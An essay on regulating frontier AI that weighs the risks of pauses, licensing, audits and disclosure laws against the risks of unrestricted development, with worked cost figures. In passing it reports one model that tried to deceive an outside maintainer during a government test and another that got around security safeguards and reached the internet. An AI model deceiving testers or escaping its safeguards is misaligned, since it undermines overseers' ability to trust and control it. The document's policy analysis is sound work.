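Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, objects that regulators look mainly at what could go wrong if developers release AI. In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she calls uncertainty "a two-sided thing". Nobody can list in advance all the harms or benefits of a new system, and early limits may prevent those benefits. By the same reasoning, anyone who imagines the worst result of releasing a model should also imagine the worst result of withholding it, such as a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop.

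*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI, and that governments should prepare to remedy harm when it occurs, perhaps through insurance. That could work for a faulty medical system or a fraud, but it is less helpful for a catastrophe. Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, and a disaster that killed millions would probably bankrupt the insurers.

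Bostrom's 2026 paper has the fullest recent list of ways a restriction could do harm, with fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many are damaging but not catastrophic, such as box-ticking that crowds out real safety work. Five kinds of side effect could plausibly end in a catastrophe. Bostrom describes how each might happen but gives no evidence of how likely it is. He also notes that even a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by attracting money for safety research.

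### Less careful developers take the lead

If one country stops developing frontier AI, others may continue. Bostrom suggests that the work could go underground, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could also shift the work within a country from companies to the armed forces, which are less open and perhaps less competent at safety research.

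This is the easiest of the five to believe, because it requires only that competitors keep competing. But the rival must be close enough to take the lead, and more dangerous than the developer it overtakes. Suppose a restriction removes 40% of the danger from the leading country's own systems, and a rival in the lead would be twice as dangerous as the leading country is now. If s is the probability that the restriction hands the lead to the rival, the restriction reduces the total danger when

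0.6 × (1 − s) + 2 × s < 1

This holds for any s below about 29%. If the rival would be five times as dangerous, the limit is about 9%. If the rival would be no more dangerous than the leader, the restriction cannot make things worse.

The calculation is crude, since it assumes that only the developer in the lead can cause a catastrophe. But it uses only the relative danger of the two countries, so a regulator can apply it without any estimate of the absolute probability. It also shows that the two sides should be arguing about how close the rival is and how much less careful it is.

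### Hardware piles up during a pause

Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a halt to training. When the halt ends, developers could combine several years of improvements in one enormous training run. Bostrom thinks this jump might be riskier than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose, for illustration, that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power and better algorithms double what developers can do with a given amount of it. After a five-year halt to training, the same budget would go about 172 times as far. If the halt also stopped research on algorithms, the budget would go about 5.4 times as far.

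Without the pause, however, developers would have reached the same level sooner. The danger comes from meeting all the changes at once. Howell gives the example of the rule that once required a man with a flag to walk in front of a car. She says pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car, so they were unprepared for the car's speed once he was gone.

A regulator can reduce this danger by lifting the limit in stages, with time to study the systems at each stage. Lifting it in stages works less well after a very long halt. In Bostrom's most extreme scenario, the halt lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and by then no government can control the models.

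### Enforcement leads to war

Under an international agreement to stop AI development, each country would gain by cheating while the others complied. Bostrom fears that some would start secret programmes, or that accusations of cheating would lead to conflict. He also suggests that a pause could cause a recession, after which people would see the world as a fight over limited resources.

Both the cheating and the conflict have precedents. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them, but nobody went to war over it. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they suspected it of hiding weapons programmes, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. So an unfounded accusation can contribute to a war, although an AI agreement would probably involve nuclear powers, which have much stronger reasons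 to avoid fighting each other.

Leaving AI unrestricted could also lead to war. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom says that systems close to human-level general intelligence might raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a motive to attack first. The risk of war is therefore an argument against a restriction only to the extent that the restriction makes war more likely than an unrestricted race would. This argument hardly applies to domestic licensing, which doesn't require policing another country.

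### Emergency powers become permanent

Governments might need a powerful system of control to enforce a pause, and Bostrom thinks this could push the future in a totalitarian direction. Howell worries that if complying with regulation is expensive enough, only the richest developers will be able to afford it, and a few companies will end up controlling the technology.

How much surveillance it takes to enforce the restriction depends on how much hardware it takes to train a dangerous model. As long as training requires large data centres full of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor them and leave the public alone. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades without turning the countries they visit into police states. If an ordinary computer were enough to train a dangerous model, a government would have to watch almost everyone.

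Unrestricted AI could also lead to dictatorship, as the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for rapid progress suggest. Someone who opposes a restriction because it might entrench a dictatorship has to explain why the restriction is more likely to do so than unrestricted AI is.

### AI arrives too late to help

Advanced AI might protect people from dangers unrelated to AI, such as natural pandemics, and from the misuse of earlier AI systems. Bostrom points out that a pause would leave the world exposed to these dangers for longer.

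His own calculations suggest that this matters less than one might expect for a short pause. In one version of his model, the annual death rate doubles as soon as superintelligence becomes possible, which adds about 200 million deaths in the first year. He calls the effect on the best length of pause "fairly modest". But the model counts only people alive today, and a greater danger would have a greater effect.

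For dangers that could kill everyone, Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021). It implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay improves the odds of a safe launch by more than the year's risk from everything else. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year, and another year of safety research would cut the danger of launching from 10% to 9%. The chance of a safe launch rises from 90% to 91%, a relative improvement of about 1.1%, so it is better to wait. If safety research has stalled, even a small risk from other sources is a reason to launch.

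The protection is also uncertain. People could use existing models for defence during a pause, and more capable models might help attackers as well as defenders.

### One standard for both sides

These five arguments show that a restriction could conceivably cause a catastrophe, but not that this threat is as credible as the threat from AI. The simplest way to compare them is to apply the same credible-threat threshold to both, by asking whether anyone can describe the steps to the catastrophe and whether anyone has observed any of those steps.

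The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a more detailed test from the philosopher David Resnik, who asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. These might appeal to precedent, analogy, or the precision of the hypothesis. The claim that a rival a year behind will overtake us during a two-year halt does fairly well by these standards, but the claim that a pause will lead to world tyranny does badly until someone says who would gain which powers and why they would keep them.

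According to the encyclopedia, the economist Alan Randall replies that the paralysis objection wrongly assumes that the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. He agrees that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat.

Daniel Steel defends a similar view with historical evidence in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He finds many cases in which governments responded to environmental dangers too late, with severe consequences, and few in which they rushed into seriously harmful regulation. *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Boyer, 2019) points out that this evidence comes from health and environmental policy, but Steel applies his principle much more widely, even to preemptive war. The evidence is relevant to ordinary safety rules for AI, but it is much weaker for a halt between military rivals, because a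 country that bans a pesticide does not usually fear that its neighbour will use the pesticide to dominate it.

A fair comparison must include good side effects too. Steel complains that people who study the unintended consequences of regulation discuss only the bad ones. The philosopher Neil Manson replies, in a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, that this is a complaint about the people and not about the method. Manson seems right, and the remedy is to use the method properly, which here means considering whether a restriction on AI might prevent a war as well as whether it might cause one.

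### Steel's two requirements

Steel's book also contains a more formal way to deal with precautions that create new dangers. He builds each version of the precautionary principle from three parts: how serious a harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. One version he favours requires governments to phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe.

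He then imposes two requirements on the precaution. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly precaution. The comparison has to be between equally effective measures, since otherwise efficiency would always favour the measure that does least.

Steel illustrates consistency with a carbon tax. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, so the principle requires action. A carbon tax might reduce global output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and Steel sees little basis for thinking this would be an economic catastrophe. The principle therefore does not forbid the tax.

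Steel believes that the consistency requirement also eliminates versions of the principle that forbid everything. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, disagrees because the requirement applies to precautions, not to the principle. A principle that forbids everything would fail to justify any precaution, but the requirement would not eliminate it. For a regulator, that result is a warning that the standard of evidence is too low. It does not justify leaving AI unregulated, because the same standard would also rule out unrestricted development.

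### A halt that a rival ignores

Suppose country A leads country B by 12 months in frontier AI. A is considering a two-year halt to training, and B has announced that it will carry on. Assume both countries progress at the same speed when unrestricted.

The first step is to check each claim against the threshold. The claim that A's own systems are dangerous meets it, for the reasons that apply to frontier AI generally. The claim that B will take the lead also meets it, since B has stated its intention and A can observe its progress. The claim that B would be more dangerous needs separate evidence, such as signs that B's developers test their models less or have weaker safeguards. Without such evidence, there is no good reason to think the halt makes a catastrophe more likely, though it might still be useless. The claim that the halt will cause a war over cheating does not meet the threshold,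 because B has not promised anything and A does not plan to make B stop.

Now suppose there is good evidence that B is more careless. Under Steel's version of the principle, a plausible mechanism connects A's halt to a catastrophe, so the principle that justifies the halt also forbids it. The halt fails the consistency requirement, and A has to look for something else. Here are some invented figures for its options:

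| Measure | Delay to A | A's lead afterwards | Danger removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year halt by A alone | 24 months | None, B leads by 12 months | Unclear, may add danger | $400 billion |
| Six-month pause by A alone | 6 months | 6 months | One fifth | $60 billion |
| Safety tests before release | 2 months | 10 months | One fifth | $10 billion |
| Two-year halt by both countries | 24 months | 12 months | One half | $400 billion |

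The pause and the tests keep A ahead, so this objection does not apply to them. The tests are more efficient than the pause because they remove as much danger at a sixth of the cost. The joint halt removes more danger than the tests but also costs more, so A cannot choose between them on efficiency and needs the bounded-cost condition or a break-even calculation. The joint halt also brings back the possibility of a war over cheating, so A would have to check it for consistency again.

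The answer depends on how far B is behind A. If B were three years behind, it would still be a year behind when A's halt ended, and the objection would fail. If A's lead were seven months shorter than estimated, even the six-month pause might let B overtake A.

### Changing the measure

A regulator can often change a restriction so that its worst case no longer arises. For example, A can write a law that takes effect only when B adopts an equivalent one. To limit surveillance, the law can confine inspectors to large data centres and expire unless the legislature renews it. If the restriction might delay AI needed to fight a pandemic, the law can exempt specialised medical systems.

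These changes can also weaken the restriction. The conditional law does nothing if B refuses, an expiry date may encourage developers to wait, and any exemption gives them a reason to describe their work as exempt. If a change removes the restriction's worst case by making the restriction useless, it does not break the tie.

Governments can also prepare before they restrict anything. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that if governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late to act proportionately. They expect the benefits of transformative AI to outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance, so they are not arguing for a halt. Improvised emergency powers are the most likely to go wrong, and a government that already employs inspectors and knows where the largest data centres are has less need for them.

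### Where judgement remains

People can apply all these tests honestly and still disagree. Steel's requirements restrict which precautions a principle can justify, but Munthe observes that they do little to help choose the principle. A government could demand strong evidence of catastrophe before acting, or very little. Either standard could lead to consistent and efficient precautions, but the sacrifices required could be very different. Using the same standard for both sides prevents favouritism but does not settle how strict it should be.

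Manson adds that Steel never defines "catastrophe". Millions of deaths are clearly catastrophic and losing 2% of output is not, but it is harder to say when an economic loss becomes a catastrophe, or how to compare it with a health catastrophe. For AI, the hardest comparison may be between extinction and a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks dictatorship is the lesser evil, because people would survive and might one day overthrow it, could accept an intrusive system of enforcement to prevent extinction. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad would accept that system only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than it raised the chance of dictatorship.

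## Applying the rule to licensing, audits and other safety duties

Three American states and the European Union already regulate frontier AI, mainly by making developers publish documents and report accidents. Bills in the US Congress go further. Some would let officials examine a model before its release, while others would let them block the release or would require a permit for advanced work. The cost to society rises steeply as the rules get stricter, mostly because of delays.

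### Duties to publish and report

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework (a plan for managing catastrophic risks) and report critical safety incidents to the state. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's AI Act, under which developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators.

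New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger.

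Illinois requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the same requirement in New York. This works more like registration than licensing. The Illinois statement lists the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing in the bill lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous. Developers may also publish their safety report on the day they release the model, so the law need not delay the release.

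The EU starts imposing duties on developers at a lower level of compute. Since August 2025, anyone who supplies a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

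### What these duties cost

Reliable estimates of compliance costs are scarce, so it is easier to ask how high they would have to be to matter. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. Suppose the company employed 200 people at $500,000 a year each to comply with safety laws, and spent another $20 million a year on audits. That would total $120 million, or about 0.18% of annual revenue. Comparing costs with revenue understates the burden, because Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but a quarter's compliance costs would equal only about 5% of that loss.

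If ten developers each spent this much, the total would be $1.2 billion a year. Spending that amount would not be a catastrophe or stop a rich country from dealing with other dangers, so the duties easily satisfy two of the three limits on cost. Whether they satisfy the third, which compares the cost with the harm prevented, depends on the size of the harm and how much the duties reduce its probability. Spending $1.2 billion a year to prevent one $1 billion accident every decade would be a bad bargain. If the danger is a $10 trillion disaster, the spending is worthwhile as long as it lowers the annual probability by at least 0.012 percentage points. If that probability is 1%, the duties have to reduce it by just over a hundredth of its value.

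### Audits, compulsory and voluntary

Publishing a safety framework achieves little if the developer ignores it. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state as the first to do so. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the audit fee must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

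But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer with lax standards could pass. The auditor does have to assess the company's internal controls in detail, which should at least expose a framework that nobody follows.

People also disagree about whether enough competent auditors exist. Tech Jack Solutions reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, sees no credible system of independent audits yet. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes the Illinois lawmaker Daniel Didech, who points to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms. If CCIA is right, the early audits will still be affordable but will reduce the danger less.

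SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised audits without a law requiring them. In September 2026 they signed an accord with President Trump, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December they agreed to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

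Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Voluntary promises impose very little burden and may well improve ordinary behaviour. But they are a poor defence in the worst case, which includes a company abandoning its promises when a competitor is about to overtake it.

### Who would have to approve a new model?

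The lightest of the congressional proposals, Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would not need the agency's approval or have to fix anything it found. An executive order of June 2026 already lets developers voluntarily offer their models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

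The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to a licence. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

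Yet the bill contains no standard of safety. On a plain reading, a developer that has joined the programme and answered every request may release its model even if the tests go badly. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and does not define what taking part involves, so officials might argue that a developer has not complied until the tests are finished. The delay could therefore range from nothing to many months. Licensing would come later, if at all, since the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI, welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation and finds only small faults.

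Other senators have discussed a power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September 2026, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. But under the outline, officials would have to make the case against a model, and it could be sold if they had none.

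The Ban Superintelligence Act reverses this, because under a permit system a developer that hears nothing from the government has to wait. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department would have complete access to their data centres and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology improved. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

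### When the developer has to prove safety

How much a permit costs society depends mainly on what the applicant must show. Within weeks or months, a developer can pass a fixed list of tests or show that its computers are hard to break into. But there is no accepted method for proving that a model will not cause a catastrophe.

Tests are much better at revealing a danger than at establishing that there is none. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in N attempts, a tester needs about 3 × N attempts without a failure. If a licensing agency borrowed Price's aviation standard of one serious failure in 10 million, it would need 30 million trials in a row without one. Even those would prove little unless the trials resembled real use and the model could not detect that it was being tested.

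Developers used to argue that their models were too weak to do serious harm. That argument gets harder to make as models improve, and several developers have already had to give it up for biological weapons.

The definition of failure matters too. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system operates beyond the scope its designers intended. That definition is reasonable for deciding which data to collect, but almost all software exceeds its intended scope at some point. If Congress later licensed only models with no such cases, almost none could qualify.

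An agency that demands proof nobody can supply will refuse every application, including those for models that are in fact safe. The licensing requirement then becomes an indefinite halt, which lasts until researchers find a method of proof the agency accepts. The average wait is five years if the chance of finding one is 20% each year, and fifty years if the chance is 2%.

The cost of waiting can be estimated roughly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the economy grows by 4% a year with ever better models and by 3% with existing ones. A delay then leaves income permanently lower than it would have been. With US income at $85,000 per person and a life valued at $10 million, the break-even probability for a licence that removes a tenth of the danger is:

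| Delay to new models | Income lower by | Break-even chance of everyone dying, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.16% | 0.014% |
| 1 year | 0.96% | 0.08% |
| 5 years | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 9.2% | 0.8% |

A longer delay would probably remove more of the danger, which would lower the figures at the bottom of the table. Counting delayed medicines would raise all the figures. Even so, compliance spending is a poor guide to the cost of a licence, because a two-month wait lowers American income by about $46 billion a year, nearly forty times the $1.2 billion in the compliance example.

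Licensing therefore seems to satisfy the bounded-cost condition if it sets requirements that developers can meet and the review is short. Licensing that requires proof of safety has to pass the same test as a ban that governments lift only on such proof.

### Evidence from other licences

Approval systems for other products have both prevented disasters and caused long delays. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, but very few in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after the law passed, although some of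 the missing drugs might not have worked.

Licensing has been more burdensome for nuclear power. Engineers have understood the physics of reactors for decades, yet NuScale, an American company that applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, did not receive it until January 2023. By its own account, the company spent more than $500 million on the application.

Governments can shorten reviews. The FDA became much faster after 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. Illinois will likewise divide the cost of running its law among large developers. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, describes an earlier Senate proposal that compared its evaluations of AI models to those of CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments for threats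 to national security. CFIUS has 45 days for a review and usually another 45 for an investigation.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. If the model is then approved automatically, an understaffed agency will let dangerous systems through, but if the developer has to keep waiting, the deadline doesn't limit the delay. Automatic approval is probably better for most models, with an exception for any model that has already failed a specified test.

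### Entrenched firms and captured regulators

Critics of licensing often say that it protects large companies from competition. The $120 million in the earlier example is 0.18% of Anthropic's revenue, but it would be 24% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. The state laws address this by exempting smaller developers from most of the duties. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold, so it would impose the same duties on a start-up as on Google. Few start-ups can afford to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but more will as computing becomes cheaper, and only Congress could approve a change to that threshold.

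Secret standards make the problem worse. The Trump administration did not publish its framework for reviewing new models, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained in a letter that the oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Senator Warner's office, 2026). A coalition of advocates made a similar case and asked the president to release the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026). These are good objections to unpublished rules, and a published list of tests would address most of them.

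Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to prevent. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Lobbying may already have weakened the state laws. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", dropping a requirement for audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. This does not prove capture, since the opponents' concerns may have been valid.

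A clearer warning comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A captured licensing system is worse than a captured reporting rule, because it can keep out competitors and delay useful products while doing little to reduce the danger. Flying is still extremely safe, so a licensing system can be worth having even if it fails badly in one case.

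### Cheap duties that barely change the worst case

A measure can satisfy every limit on cost and still get no support from maximin. If human extinction is possible both with and without SB 53, maximin ranks the two options equally, even if the law makes extinction less likely. Maximin supports a duty only if the duty makes the worst outcome less bad or no longer a credible possibility, and publishing a document is unlikely to do either.

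The Illinois law shows how limited such duties can be. The Mythos 5 incident, in which the model tried to deceive an outside software maintainer during a government test, does not seem to fit its definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, and the definition covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer outside an evaluation. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes.

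A supporter of cheap duties should therefore rely on expected value. If the duties cost $1.2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, duties that remove a tenth of the danger break even when the annual probability of catastrophe is 0.12%. If they remove only a thousandth, that probability must be 12%, which hardly anyone thinks it is. The case for a safety law therefore depends on evidence that it would reduce the danger, and people who defend one by describing how terrible an AI catastrophe would be haven't provided that evidence.

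Reports and audits can also be worth having because regulators learn from them. If incident reports showed that dangerous behaviour was rare and easy to correct, a government might avoid an unnecessary pause, and if they showed the opposite, it could act sooner. Opponents of heavier restrictions have as much reason to want that information as supporters do. In the table above, a one-year delay lowers American income by about $280 billion a year, so duties costing $1.2 billion a year would pay for themselves if they raised the chance of avoiding one such mistaken delay by about half a percentage point.

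## Applying the rule to temporary pauses

Whether a temporary pause satisfies the bounded-cost condition depends on how long it lasts, what work it stops, who takes part and what ends it. An argument for a company postponing one training run by six weeks is therefore not an argument for a group of countries stopping all AI research for two years, though both are temporary pauses.

### Paying to keep an option open

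Maximin alone gives a pause little support, because developers could still cause human extinction after it ends. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, the other principle in Sunstein's 2006 article, is a better foundation. Under this principle, regulators who face a possible irreversible harm, and are unsure when it might happen or how likely it is, should be willing to pay up to the option value to keep their options open until they know more.

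The idea comes from economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision whether to build on a piece of wilderness. Someone who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after building on it. So waiting has extra value if people expect to learn in the meantime what the wilderness is worth.

Suppose a new model would bring benefits of $1 trillion if it is safe and do $10 trillion of harm if it is not, and there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of $450 billion. A one-year pause would sacrifice 5% of the benefits. If tests during that year were certain to reveal any danger, pausing would have an expected value of about $900 billion, because the developer would cancel an unsafe release. If the tests could reveal nothing, the expected value would be about $400 billion, so immediate release would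 be better. The two options have equal expected value when the tests have a 9.5% chance of revealing a danger that exists.

Maximin's defenders say nobody has a number like the 5% in this example for AI. But a pause can help supply one by giving researchers time to measure how often models deceive their operators, or how often monitoring catches the deception. The worst-case argument for a pause therefore gets weaker as this research succeeds, because regulators with a usable estimate should go back to comparing expected values.

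Time lost to a pause can't be recovered either. Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction, so the principle has to concern serious losses. A pause can cause serious irreversible losses too, such as deaths from delayed medicines and the permanent loss of a lead over a rival. A regulator therefore has to compare the irreversible losses on both sides, and can't decide just by pointing out that extinction is permanent.

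### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's delay

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It asked them to use the time to agree on safety rules. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no major developer paused. The letter gave no test for whether six months had been enough.

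By 2026 some of the pressure came from inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes a letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

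Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

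Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The company has separately stopped the general release of new frontier models while its safety measures catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later ones more capable. This wait is a first step towards preventing AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

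Amodei thinks developers can reduce the risk from AI by spending time on training, inspecting and guarding their models carefully, so he rejects the picture of AI development as a dice roll with fixed odds. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

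He describes six weeks as a substantial sacrifice, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But this is weak evidence about the cost, because it is one day's trading in a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

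These pauses and proposals differ in almost every feature that matters to the test:

| Pause | What stops | Who takes part | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (proposed) | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | After at least six months |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | January, or later if safety progress is too slow |
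| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Anthropic | After 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same | All frontier AI companies under the law | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |

### How six weeks can amount to three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

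The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The group projects progress with and without a measure, repeats this for a wide range of assumptions, and takes the median difference. ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model for *AI Takeoff*, explains that the original uses a fixed forecast in which computing power grows about 180% a year. It also assumes that AI rapidly gets better at choosing which experiments to run as the technology advances.

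The delay does so little under these assumptions because, while the training run is on hold, researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have and the company keeps adding chips. When the run starts, it can use better methods and more hardware, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

The 14-day wait is a third as long but has a larger effect, because it applies to every new frontier model and slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's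 model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

These numbers depend on the assumption that AI will soon be doing much of the research. In ronbodkin's variant, one kind of research judgement improves at a sixth of the speed, and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. If progress depends mainly on large training runs, delaying one by six weeks might set progress back by nearly six weeks. So the estimate of 2 to 3 days is best read as the result of one plausible model in which the training run does not limit progress.

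If that model is right, the delay costs very little. On the growth assumptions from the licensing example, holding back the whole frontier for six weeks would lower American income by about $32 billion a year, while a delay of two or three days would lower it by about $2 billion a year. But the benefit is also small, since the dangers would arrive only two or three days later. If a pause costs little because it changes little, its low cost is not a reason to adopt it.

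The delay could still be worthwhile because of what Anthropic does during it. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal, that protection lasts after training resumes, but an estimate of how long the pause delays dangerous capabilities does not include it. The way to judge this pause is therefore by what the company has fixed by January.

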